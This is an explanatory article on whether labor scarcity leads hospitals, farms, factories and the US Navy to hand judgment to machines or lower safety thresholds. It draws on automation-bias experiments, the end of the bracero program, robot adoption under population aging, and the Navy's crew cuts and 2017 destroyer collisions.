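# Labor scarcity as a pressure to hand judgment over to AI systems

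## Shortage, judgment and safety thresholds: the background

Labor scarcity means that too few qualified people are willing to do a job on the terms an employer offers. Hospitals, armies, police forces and transport agencies that are short of workers can leave work undone, give their existing staff more of it, or give some of it to machines. For most of the history of automation, machines took over routine physical and clerical work. Software now also helps make decisions that people used to make by judging each case, such as which patient needs a doctor or whether a shape on a camera feed is an intruder. The question is whether institutions that cannot find enough people let software into such decisions with weaker proof of safety, or weaker human supervision, than they would accept if fully staffed.

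In an invented example, a hospital ward has 24 patients and two nurses on the night shift, though the hospital's own rule requires four. A *staffing standard* is an official rule or target, like this one, for how many people a task needs. Each nurse can check about six patients an hour. The hospital has software that ranks all 24 patients by estimated risk, based on their pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and recent notes.

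Deciding whom to see first takes *discretionary judgment*, which means that rules do not settle the decision and someone must weigh the particular situation. One patient came out of surgery at noon and has a slightly fast pulse; another has normal readings but is confused and keeps trying to get out of bed. The software offers *decision support*, which means that it recommends and the nurse keeps the formal power to decide. If the nurses simply work down the list, though, this is a *handover*, in which a decision, or a step that in practice settles it, passes from a person to a machine.

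Before turning on the software, the hospital had to set a *safety threshold*, the level of performance or proof it requires to let a system or a smaller crew do the work. Most thresholds need a *comparator*, something to measure the system against. On the ward that could be a full team of four, the two overloaded nurses actually on shift, or nobody at all. Software may miss more problems than four rested nurses would and still miss fewer than two tired ones, and for a patient nobody is watching, almost any alarm is an improvement. During a shortage, a hospital can therefore leave its rule ("no worse than current care") unchanged and still approve a system that it would have rejected when fully staffed. Some regulators apply a formal test of this kind, the *equivalent level of safety*, which requires whoever proposes a new arrangement to show that it is at least as safe as the one it replaces.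 The result of this test also depends a good deal on whether the new arrangement is compared with the planned crew or with the people who actually report for work.

*Oversight* of a system in use consists of testing, training, review, the power to override it, and accountability. On the ward, somebody has to compare last month's rankings with what happened to the patients, and somebody has to teach new nurses when to distrust the list. These are jobs for experienced nurses, so the shortage that makes the software attractive also leaves fewer people to supervise it. Their absence matters more because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

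### Where shortages come from

The hospital may be short two nurses because there are fewer young people to recruit, because pay or working conditions drive qualified nurses elsewhere, because managers or legislators decided not to fund the posts, or because a war or strike suddenly took them away. The hospital's alternatives to buying software depend on the cause.

Demography is the slowest of these causes and the hardest to reverse. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich. *OECD Employment Outlook 2025* (Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues, 2025) projected that their combined population aged 20 to 64 will shrink by 8% between 2023 and 2060. The fall exceeds 30% in a quarter of the countries and reaches 46% in South Korea, while the age group still grows in Australia, Canada, Israel and Mexico. A later OECD statement, reprinted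 in Pension Policy International's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems*, put the fall in the working-age population at 13% over the next 40 years. Spread evenly, a decline of 8% by 2060 is about 0.2% a year, and Korea's is about 1.7%. Losses this gradual can severely deplete an army or a profession over a generation, but they do not by themselves leave a hospital ward without staff in a single winter.

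The remedies for ageing are also slow or partial. Bassanini and colleagues estimate that higher birth rates would help only after several decades. Raising migration to a level that only a quarter of countries exceeded in 2021–24 would add 0.13 percentage points to the median country's yearly growth in output per person, compared with no net migration. Closing the employment gap between men and women would add 0.2 points across the OECD, and about half of the countries could gain at least as much by keeping older people in work at the rate of the best performers. These estimates are for whole economies and are of little use to a hospital that needs a night nurse, but they suggest that an institution facing a shrinking population has a better excuse for turning to machines than one facing any of the other causes.

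Where poor pay or conditions cause a shortage, qualified people exist but work elsewhere or have stopped working. Better pay, predictable shifts or safer workloads may bring some of them back within months. The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) reports that shortages had eased by early 2026, but labor markets were still tighter than in most of the decade before the pandemic. It lists population ageing and poor job quality in certain sectors among the reasons. In the European Union, about one industrial firm in six and one service firm in five still said that a lack of labor limited their output. The OECD found no correlation between a sector's typical pay and how much its labor market had tightened since 2015, which is evidence against blaming shortages on low pay alone. However, pay is only one part of job quality, and a well-paid job can still involve night shifts, violence or burnout.

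When a budget decision causes a shortage, the institution or its funder can end it by spending money. How long that takes depends on training. A hospital can fill a frozen post quickly if applicants are waiting, but a profession that closed its training places years ago has to wait for new graduates. A shortage caused by a strike ends with a settlement. Losses in war may continue for years, and replacements have to be trained during the fighting, so the pressure to use whatever works today is strongest then.

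A shortage usually has several causes, and distinguishing them matters because they affect whether it is fair to compare software with the existing staff. If a hospital could have hired two more nurses but chose not to, its own choice made "better than two overloaded nurses" an easier standard for its software to meet. If it could not have hired more nurses at any realistic wage, two overloaded nurses are the actual alternative. A temporary shortage adds another difficulty, because software that a hospital buys to get through a six-week strike may well still be running when the nurses return.

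### A ladder of handover

Handover comes in degrees. Five rungs are enough to describe most systems, here with the ward as the example.

| Rung | What the machine does | What the nurse still does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows every patient's readings | Decides whom to see, from all the readings |
| Filters | Ranks the patients, or hides those with low scores | Chooses, mostly among the patients near the top |
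| Recommends | Names one patient to see next | Accepts or refuses |
| Acts unless stopped | Pages a doctor after two minutes | Can cancel within the two minutes |
| Acts alone | Pages a doctor and records it | Can read the record afterwards |

Engineers have drawn finer scales of automation. One that SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, applies to air traffic control starts with a computer that offers no help. At successive levels, the computer prioritizes alternatives, recommends one, executes it once a person approves, allows only a limited time for a veto, and finally acts first and informs the person afterwards. For AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.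 For the approver level, the paper lists as an open question how to prevent "meaningless approvals", in which a person clicks yes without judging anything.

Scales of this kind sort systems by the formal powers of the person, so they can miss judgment that passes to the software through filtering. If four nurses each check six patients an hour, they see all 24 within the hour, and the software's ranking determines only who waits longest. Two nurses see only twelve, and the ranking in effect determines which twelve they don't see. No rule requires this, and either nurse is free to check the patient ranked nineteenth, but she would usually need to have looked at the patient already to have a reason to. Halving the staff therefore passes more judgment to the software, even though the written rules and the software's level on the scale stay the same.

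Judgment depends heavily on time and attention, which a short-staffed shift lacks. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars concerned with military robots, calls a ranked list of targets particularly problematic because people may tend to take the top item unless they have the time and attention to deliberate.

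The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar view of credit scores in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and weights behind it as a trade secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judges held that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it is itself the automated decision. Otherwise, they reasoned, the agency would owe the borrower no explanation because it had formally decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it generally does not know how the score was produced. The ruling interprets one article of data-protection law and depends on the referring court's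 finding about how banks respond to low scores. Applying its reasoning to the ward would require showing that nurses seldom depart from the list.

In Britain, a decision by the police or another law-enforcement body counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, under the amended statutory provisions headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), fully in force since February 5, 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, applies the same test more widely in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (March 31, 2026). The chapter *What is ADM?* gives an example close to the invented ward, in which a system predicts patients' risk and triages them on that basis. This is automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. Chambers' legal commentary *What does the ICO's warning against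 automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains to employers that meaningful involvement requires a human who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The two nurses have that authority all night, but whether they have time to use it depends on the roster.

### Automation bias

Automation bias affects the patients a nurse considers with the machine's answer already in front of her, whereas filtering affects those she never gets to. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Its size seems to vary a good deal with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result.

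*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology staff, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with a real AI model's estimates beside them. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, a ten-second countdown put the participants under time pressure on half of the images.

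The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a wrong judgment in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Of those 38 switches to a wrong judgment, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without, but the errors were larger with it, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4. Participants also relied on the AI more under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. With only 38 switches to a wrong judgment, the equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure does not affect how often they occur, and Rosbach and colleagues note that a countdown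 is a poor imitation of a heavy caseload.

Average accuracy still improved with the AI, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. Hurried specialists missed the true value by an average of 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 without it, so the AI seems to have reduced their error by about 3 points. Unhurried specialists without the AI missed by 13.6, and the gain is only 1.3 when measured against them. The AI round always came second, so practice may account for part of either gain, and the gap between hurried and unhurried work was barely significant even in the unaided round. Still, an institution that tested such a tool only on its overstretched staff would record more than twice the benefit it would find by comparing them with unaided staff who had time to think.

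The 7% also understates what happens when the advice is wrong, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave fictional cases to 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses. The participants accepted half of the deliberately wrong recommendations, although they reported trusting those less than the correct ones. They never judged the cases unaided, so some of them may not have known the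 answer, and they came from a paid online panel that did not check their licenses. Still, the results suggest that nurses' skepticism may not be a reliable safeguard for hospitals, since participants often accepted advice they said they trusted less.

Staff shortages may discourage people from correcting AI systems because corrections take effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. None of these experiments varied the number of staff on a shift, so extending their findings about hurry and effort to staff shortages remains an inference, though a reasonable one.

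### The claim and its rivals

The claim that labor scarcity pushes judgment over to machines has three parts, and some can be true while others are false. The first is that institutions short of people automate sooner, or more, than similar institutions with enough of them. Economists have tried to establish this for farms and factories. The second is that scarcity speeds up the automation of judgment in particular. A hospital that buys a robot to carry linen because it cannot find porters is an example of the first part but not the second, since it has handed over no judgment. The robot may even give nurses more time to use their own judgment.

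The third part is that scarcity lowers the safety threshold or lets the use of a system expand faster than its oversight. A lowered threshold tends to leave a written record, such as a revised staffing standard or a waived test. Lagging oversight is harder to see, because the formal requirements stay the same while the reviews and training don't happen. Proving either would require knowing what the same institution would have demanded with a full staff, which nobody can observe directly. The available substitutes are the rules before and after a shortage, similar institutions that had enough staff, and the reasons officials gave at the time. Those reasons call for some caution, since a shortage is easier to defend publicly than a wish to cut payroll.

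Proving the third part would not show that the institution chose badly, either. If the only alternative is a patient whom nobody watches, lowering the safety threshold for the software may save lives, and even a rough numerical model helps in deciding how far to lower it. The main rival explanations are that institutions automate to cut costs whether or not they can hire, that enemy jamming forces armies to let weapons steer themselves once the radio link to the operator fails, and that the machines have become good enough to meet the old thresholds.

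## Farms and factories: does a shortage of workers cause automation?

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this *induced innovation*. The historian John Habakkuk later used the idea to explain why technology advanced faster in the nineteenth-century United States, where workers were scarce, than in Britain. Many standard models of economic growth imply instead that a larger supply of labor encourages technical progress.

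*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) showed that scarcity can encourage or discourage a technology, depending on how advances in it affect the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more worker. If advances reduce that extra output, the technology is *strongly labor saving* and scarcity encourages it. If they increase it, the technology is *strongly labor complementary* and scarcity discourages it.

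Suppose a field holds 100 tons of tomatoes and each picker can bring in 5 tons before the crop spoils. A harvesting machine can bring in 50 tons by itself. A farmer with 20 pickers gains nothing from the machine, because the pickers can clear the field without it, but a farmer with ten pickers gains 50 tons. Once that farmer has the machine, an eleventh picker would add nothing to the harvest. By contrast, better clippers that let each picker bring in 6 tons help a farmer with ten pickers more than a farmer with five, adding 10 tons for the first and 5 for the second.

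If output is F(L, θ), where L is the number of workers and θ is the level of technology, then technology is strongly labor saving when ∂²F/∂L∂θ is negative. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the inequality means both that better technology makes an extra worker less valuable and that having fewer workers makes better technology more valuable.

A shortage of nurses makes hospital software more useful if it takes over part of their work, but less useful if it raises alarms that a nurse must answer. Acemoglu's condition therefore suggests that a shortage favors systems high on the ladder of handover, which need little from the staff, over systems that give a well-staffed team better information.

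### The end of the bracero program

The best-known test of induced innovation comes from American farms. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico allowed farmers to hire *braceros*, Mexican laborers on temporary contracts. The program grew to supply almost half a million seasonal workers a year. The Kennedy administration made braceros much more expensive to hire in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. Both administrations mainly wanted to improve wages and employment for American farm workers.

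In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) tested whether the loss of braceros raised wages. They collected wage and employment records from government archives and compared states by how heavily they had relied on braceros in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20% of hired seasonal farm labor. Other states had used a few or none. If the loss of braceros raised wages, wages should have risen faster after 1964 in the states that lost the most workers.

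In a state where braceros had been 30% of seasonal labor, the researchers' model predicts that their removal would raise wages by about 12% if farmers kept the same equipment, methods and crops, and by about 3% if farmers could add equipment but not change technology or crops. The data are inconsistent with both predictions. Wages rose more slowly in the states that lost braceros than in states that had never had any, and the estimated effect on wages was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Employment of American seasonal workers did not measurably increase either.

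Clemens and colleagues propose that farmers changed how they produced and what they grew. Where hand-picking and machine-picking exist side by side, many farmers have little preference between them at the going wage. When there are fewer workers, slight upward pressure on wages is enough to make more farmers switch to machines. These switches reduce demand for pickers, so the wage returns to its earlier level. A shortage can therefore cause a good deal of automation without a visible rise in pay.

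California's tomato growers fit this account closely. Harvesting machines that roughly doubled output per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them. Adoption rose sharply immediately after the braceros left. It did not jump in Ohio, which the change did not affect. Evidence from cotton harvesting and sugar-beet field preparation also supports this account.

The researchers tracked the output of nine important bracero crops, comparing states by how much they had relied on braceros. Tomato and cotton production dipped modestly and soon recovered, while sugar beet production fell further and for longer. No comparably advanced machine was available for the other six crops (asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, citrus and melons), and five of them showed large and lasting declines.

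Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarizes older studies of single crops. One estimated that winter melon acreage fell by 26% and wages in that crop rose by 67%. Michigan's pickle growers cut their cucumber acreage in 1965 and 1966, then expanded it in 1967 as mechanical harvesters spread. A blog's summary is weak evidence, but the melon figure doesn't necessarily contradict the flat wages that Clemens and colleagues found. They measured farm wages across whole states, and in their model, pay can rise in a crop without a machine until growers find a more profitable use for the land.

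The evidence counts against two objections to the study. The first is that growers stopped defending the program because they already had machines, which would mean that technology caused the shortage. But support in Congress collapsed in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros. The second is that farmers replaced braceros with unauthorized Mexican workers, which would mean that there was no real shortage. But official records show that more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 returned to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise substantially in the following years. The study's finding on wages is better supported than its explanation for it, because the evidence on machines comes from a few crops and states.

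The shortage also seems to have encouraged invention. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2023) used a text search to match patents to crops and found that patents rose sharply for the crops most affected by the end of the program. The effect was stronger for technology that helps with labor-intensive tasks. San also found that changes in farm values indicate the policy hurt farm owners. Farmers bought the machines because they had lost a cheaper or better option, so their purchases don't show that the machines were better than a full workforce.

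### Aging and industrial robots

Aging removes workers over decades, whereas the bracero program ended on a single day. Aging also mainly makes certain kinds of workers scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that middle-aged and younger people do most of the manual work in factories, while older workers more often have other jobs. When a population ages, factories run short of the workers industrial robots can replace.

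They measured aging as the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They used the expected change in this ratio between 1990 and 2025, because a company uses a robot for about 12 years and has to plan ahead when buying one. They compared this change with the growth in industrial robots per thousand industrial workers in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. In the half of these countries that were aging faster, the average rose from 0.87 to 5.05 robots per thousand workers. In the other half, it rose from 0.40 to 1.90.

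Aging by itself accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. This is a correlation, so it does not mean that aging caused 35% of the world's robots. In the main estimate, an increase of 0.20 in the ratio, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, goes with three more robots per thousand workers over the whole period, or about half of the actual gap between the two countries.

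Automation could also affect aging, since modernizing industries may attract young migrants and so change a country's age structure. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of aging predicted by birth rates between 1950 and 1984, since future robot prices did not influence those birth rates. The estimate barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.16 extra robots per thousand workers per year for the same difference in aging. Low birth rates might still go with other national traits that favor robots, such as better schooling, but the result held after controlling for education, women's employment and labor-market institutions. Comparing faster and slower periods of aging within the same country gave similar though less precise estimates.

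The pattern across industries also supports the researchers' explanation. An increase of 0.10 in the age ratio is associated with 0.25 more robot installations a year per thousand workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on middle-aged workers, but only 0.05 more in textiles, which rely on them much less. Once the researchers accounted for the age ratio, changes in total population had no relationship with robot adoption. Predicting automation therefore requires knowing which workers are missing and whether machines can do their jobs, not only that the workforce is shrinking.

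The evidence within the United States is weaker. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots for the 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that approximate local labor markets, so they recorded whether each zone had a robot integrator, a company that installs and maintains robots. In the plain comparison, an increase of 0.10 in the age ratio went with a rise of only about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of having an integrator, and the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. When they used past birth rates to predict aging, the rise was 6.45 points, against an average chance of 20%. Americans move between regions much more readily than people move between countries, which is a good reason to prefer the larger estimate, but the local result then depends almost entirely on the birth-rate method.

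The study covers industrial machines, not the robots and sensors that some care homes now install. More importantly for decisions that take judgment, it found that aging was not linked to more computer imports or more patents for computers and software. Scarcity of factory workers seems to have encouraged machines that do factory work, but not information technology in general.

### Shortages and AI

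In *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026) examined 2,973 German firms. One survey asked the firms how many of their 2017 vacancies they had failed to fill, filled late or filled with someone who lacked the required skills. The next survey asked whether they used AI. Among firms that had trouble hiring, 4.2% had recently adopted AI, compared with 2.1% of the others.

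The difference remained after the researchers controlled for size, industry, research spending and the share of staff who were graduates. An average-sized firm with no unfilled posts had an estimated 2.4% chance of adopting AI. Five unfilled posts added 2.2 percentage points to that chance, whereas hiring five more people added only 0.2. These figures are rough because only 86 firms in the sample had adopted AI. However, shortages also predicted adoption in later surveys covering the years up to 2024.

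The link was concentrated in firms looking for university graduates, especially in computing, mathematics, science or engineering. Carioli and colleagues interpret this as firms using AI to make up for missing experts. If so, scarcity can encourage firms to automate skilled work as well as physical labor. Another explanation is that firms already planning to use AI advertise for computer scientists and cannot find them. To guard against this, the researchers predicted each firm's shortage from the number of people working at bankrupt companies nearby and from other firms' vacancies in the same district and sector. The result held, although a sector may have many vacancies because it is growing and digitizing quickly.

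Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found a different pattern for age when they compared AI use in 24 industries across 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was highest where workers aged 25 to 49 made up most of the staff. It was lower where the workforce was very young or tilted toward people over 50, although the link with older workers was weak on average and clear only in industries whose tasks AI affects little. These results are compatible with the findings on robots, since an industry with many older employees is not necessarily short of workers. But the fact that aging countries turned to robots is not enough reason to assume that an aging profession will turn to AI.

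Cette and colleagues also found less adoption where more firms reported obstacles such as a lack of expertise, unsuitable data or incompatible equipment. In Acemoglu's terms, AI may save the labor of one group of workers and complement that of another. A hospital short of nurses has a reason to buy software that ranks patients, but it may put off the purchase if it is also short of people who understand such software.

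### What does not carry over to judgment

Picking tomatoes also involves small decisions, such as whether a fruit is ripe. When a machine makes them, the grower can see its mistakes the same day, and each one wastes a single tomato. Anyone looking at the crop could see that the early harvesters were unsuitable for delicate tomatoes sold fresh. The shortage of workers made growers more willing to pay for a machine, but bruised fruit was still hard to sell.

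Suppose the software on the ward ranks a patient nineteenth, neither nurse reaches her, and she dies before morning. Her death is not enough to establish whether the ranking was wrong, because other patients with the same readings recover and some patients die despite a nurse's visit. Only a review of many such cases could find the error, and a shortage makes that review less likely. The harm falls on the patient and her family, while the hospital keeps the savings in staff time. The hospital may therefore lack the immediate financial reason that growers had to reject a bad machine. For this reason, the fact that farms and factories automate when workers are scarce is weak evidence about whether hospitals lower their safety thresholds.

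### Doing less

Besides hiring or automating, employers can respond to a shortage by doing less, as growers did when they cut back on crops that no machine could pick. In a 2019 survey that Carioli and colleagues cite, about 15% of German firms said a lack of qualified staff had delayed their innovation projects. *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure* (Harford, He and Qiu, 2026) found that firms short of workers move faster toward labor-saving technology, but that their ability to do so depends partly on access to financing. A company that cannot afford the machines can still slow down.

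Doing less is harder for a public institution, but seldom impossible. The ward's rule requires four nurses for 24 patients, or one for every six, so two nurses could meet it if the hospital closed twelve beds. That may be safer than keeping all 24 beds open with the software if another hospital can take the twelve patients turned away, but it may well be less safe if they would go home untreated. The hospital's managers also have a reason unrelated to safety to prefer the software, because they would have to defend closed beds in public, while the harm from a bad ranking might never be discovered.

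## The US Navy's smaller crews and the collisions of 2017

In the early 2000s, the US Navy chose to start sailing its warships with fewer people, unlike the growers, who lost the braceros because the federal government ended a program. Under a policy called *optimal manning*, the Navy removed about one in six enlisted sailors from its cruisers and destroyers, expecting technology and new routines to make up for them. It began to reverse the policy in 2010.

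The Navy wanted smaller crews to save money. In the Office of Naval Research's 2000 study *Optimizing Surface Ship Manning*, an advisory panel called NRAC explained that the Navy's budget had fallen by 40% since 1985 while the cost of operating and supporting the fleet had barely changed. Unless that cost came down, too little money would be left to replace and modernize ships. The panel also believed that a trial called Smart Ship had shown that new technology and better routines could shrink a crew without reducing what the ship could do.

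### How the Navy justified fewer sailors

The fullest account of the cuts is *Military Readiness* (2010), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Navy sets a ship's crew in four steps. Analysts measure the hours of work to be done at sea, and a computer model converts them into a required number of sailors. The Navy then decides how many of those posts it can pay for, and finally assigns whoever is available. Optimal manning reduced the work measured in the first step, and at about the same time the Navy changed the model used in the second.

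In October 2001, the Navy began pilot projects on the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius to find work it could eliminate. It merged several watch stations, so that one sailor did what several had done, and stopped posting lookouts on the left and right sides of the ship in ordinary conditions at sea. Removing the lookouts was the closest the policy came to handing judgment to machines, because a lookout judges whether a light on the horizon is worth reporting, and without one, more of that judgment depends on radar and on the officers who read it. Airlines had already made a similar change when they dropped the third crew member from the cockpit. GAO found that the Navy had supported these cuts with task analyses and work studies, and in March 2004 the Navy extended them to its other cruisers and destroyers.

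The changes to the model had much weaker support. In February 2002, a Navy headquarters office told the Navy Manpower Analysis Center, which runs the model, to change the model's assumptions to reduce the number of sailors required. The standard workweek rose from 67 to 70 hours, so a ship needed about 96 sailors instead of 100 for the same 6,700 hours of weekly work. The office also cut an allowance for setting up and putting away equipment from 30% to 15%, and a general productivity allowance from 20% to between 2% and 8%.

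GAO found no evidence that anyone had done the analysis that the Navy's rules required for such changes. Officials cited a 2001 study of the workweek, but it covered a single ship, and the researchers had warned against applying it to others. The Naval Audit Service criticized the changes in 2005, and the Navy answered that it had requested money for a proper study. Five years later, GAO found no sign that the study had been done.

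The officials also said, more frankly, that ships had always sailed with fewer people than the model required, so they considered the requirements inflated and lowered them to match the posts the Navy was already funding.

| Average enlisted sailors per ship | Cruisers, 2001 | Cruisers, 2009 | Destroyers, 2001 | Destroyers, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the model | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
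| Funded posts | 345 | 295 | 292 | 251 |
| Assigned to the ship | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |

In 2001, the average cruiser had 89% of the enlisted sailors that the Navy said it needed. By 2009 it had 97%, with 51 fewer people. Most of the shortage had disappeared because the Navy had lowered the number it said it needed. The hospital in the invented example could end its shortage in the same way, by requiring two nurses instead of four. American aviation officials have since lowered their staffing targets for air traffic controllers.

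The Navy treated an existing shortfall as proof that the missing sailors were unnecessary. The officials' reasoning isn't absurd, since a standard that no ship ever meets may well be too high. But the fact that ships had coped with fewer people was a reason to study how they had done it and what they had left undone. The Navy clearly lowered a safety threshold without the evidence its own rules demanded. It did so to save money, not because sailors were scarce, and they became scarce on its ships as a result.

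### The Balisle review

The Navy was cutting training as well. In January 2003, it replaced a six-month course for new officers, which included practice in simulators and on patrol craft, with six computer discs that they worked through after joining their ships. Officials estimated that this saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the 11 ships that GAO visited reported that people trained by computer needed more teaching on board, and many added that smaller crews left fewer people to teach them. But in a single test of a new engineering course for enlisted sailors, students retained more than those taught the old way, although the Navy did not track how they did aboard ship.

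GAO could not show that the smaller crews had made ships less safe. Serious mishaps on cruisers and destroyers rose from one in 2001 to seven in 2006, fell to three in each of the next two years and returned to seven in 2009. Inspectors found one of the 59 ships they examined between 2003 and 2007 unfit for sustained combat, and six of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO considered the numbers too small to establish a trend. It also learned that crews could no longer prepare for these inspections alone and borrowed people from other ships and from shore, so the ships may have looked better kept during inspections than they usually were.

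In 2009, the fleet's commanders ordered their own review, led by retired vice admiral Philip Balisle. According to a statement at a U.S. House hearing, Balisle's panel concluded that the readiness of surface ships had fallen well below the level needed for reliable, sustained operations at sea. Armed Forces Journal's *Head count* reports that the panel named the crew cuts as an important contributor to the ships' poor material condition. In January 2011, the Navy's second-ranking admiral, Jonathan Greenert, told a naval association that the service had "taken too much risk in things like optimal manning".

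The crew cuts were one of several cost-saving measures. CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, listed others from the same years, including merged repair centers, smaller training groups and sailors lent to the Army and Marine Corps. Nobody can say how much of the decline the crew cuts alone caused, but they do not seem to have produced the expected savings. The Day's *Navy underestimated manpower it needs for ships* reports that a later GAO audit found that personnel costs, maintenance costs and repair backlogs all rose between 2003 and 2012. They kept rising for most types of ship afterwards, so the cuts cannot fully explain the increases either.

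### The USS Fitzgerald

The destroyer Fitzgerald left Yokosuka, Japan, on June 16, 2017. The crew's day began at 6 a.m., when shore leave ended, according to the timeline in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The ship took on ammunition in the afternoon, practiced helicopter landings until after 9 p.m. and ran small boats until about 11 p.m., after which the captain left the bridge.

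At around 1 a.m., three merchant ships were approaching from the right, and the international rules for avoiding collisions required the Fitzgerald to keep clear of them. At 1:20, a junior officer saw one of them, the container ship ACX Crystal, noted that its course would cross the destroyer's, and two minutes later recommended slowing down. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for safe navigation, replied that slowing would complicate the situation, apparently still expecting the Crystal to pass 1,500 yards away. The ships collided just after 1:30, and seven sailors died.

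The sailors acting as lookouts had watched only the left side, although all three ships were on the right. Optimal manning had dropped the side lookouts, but the Navy listed the gap as a failure of seamanship. The gap probably made little difference, because the junior officer had seen the Crystal ten minutes before the collision. The officers' poor use of the information they had was a larger problem. The Navy found that they did not know the collision rules well enough, that the radar operators had not tuned their sets properly, and that key supervisors did not use the system through which merchant ships broadcast their positions. The officer of the deck also repeatedly failed to call the captain when the captain's orders required it.

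The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*, attributed the collision mainly to the failure of the Fitzgerald's bridge team to act early. The contributing causes it listed include the Navy's poor oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue, and the late reaction of the ACX Crystal's crew.

### The USS John S. McCain

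Nine weeks later, on August 21, the destroyer John S. McCain was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn. One helmsman was both steering the ship and controlling its engines from a touch-screen console. The captain had ordered the steering into a backup manual mode. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), this mode removed a safeguard against accidentally transferring steering to another station.

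At 5:19, the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the engines at the same time, and ordered a second sailor, at the adjacent *lee helm* station, to take over the engines. While making the change, a sailor unintentionally transferred the steering to the lee helm as well, and the rudder moved to the center. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right against the current, so the ship began to turn left. The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the lee helm.

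The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The two throttles were not linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. For more than a minute, the faster right propeller pushed the ship further left. Sailors at an emergency station in the stern then took over the steering and briefly turned the rudder the wrong way. Just over three minutes after the accidental transfer, the McCain crossed the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

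### Crewing, training and design

The touch screen contributed only to the McCain collision. One of the NTSB's 27 findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, is that the console's design made the operators' errors more likely. The news site gCaptain points out that ships had used the system for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to make do. A record without major incidents can therefore be weak evidence that a control system is safe, particularly if dangerous combinations of settings and traffic are rare.

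The NTSB also blamed inadequate training and instructions. The written procedures on the McCain's bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the training did not ensure that sailors could do it. An emergency button on the console would have restored the steering, and the NTSB thought that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. Several of the sailors who handled the steering were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, whose controls were quite different. The Navy recorded this as a training failure, but it may also have been a crewing failure if the McCain borrowed sailors because it had too few of its own.

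The NTSB found that fatigue had impaired the watch team's awareness and its response to the apparent loss of steering. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) reports that the lee helmsman had not slept the night before, while the 14 others on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of rest.

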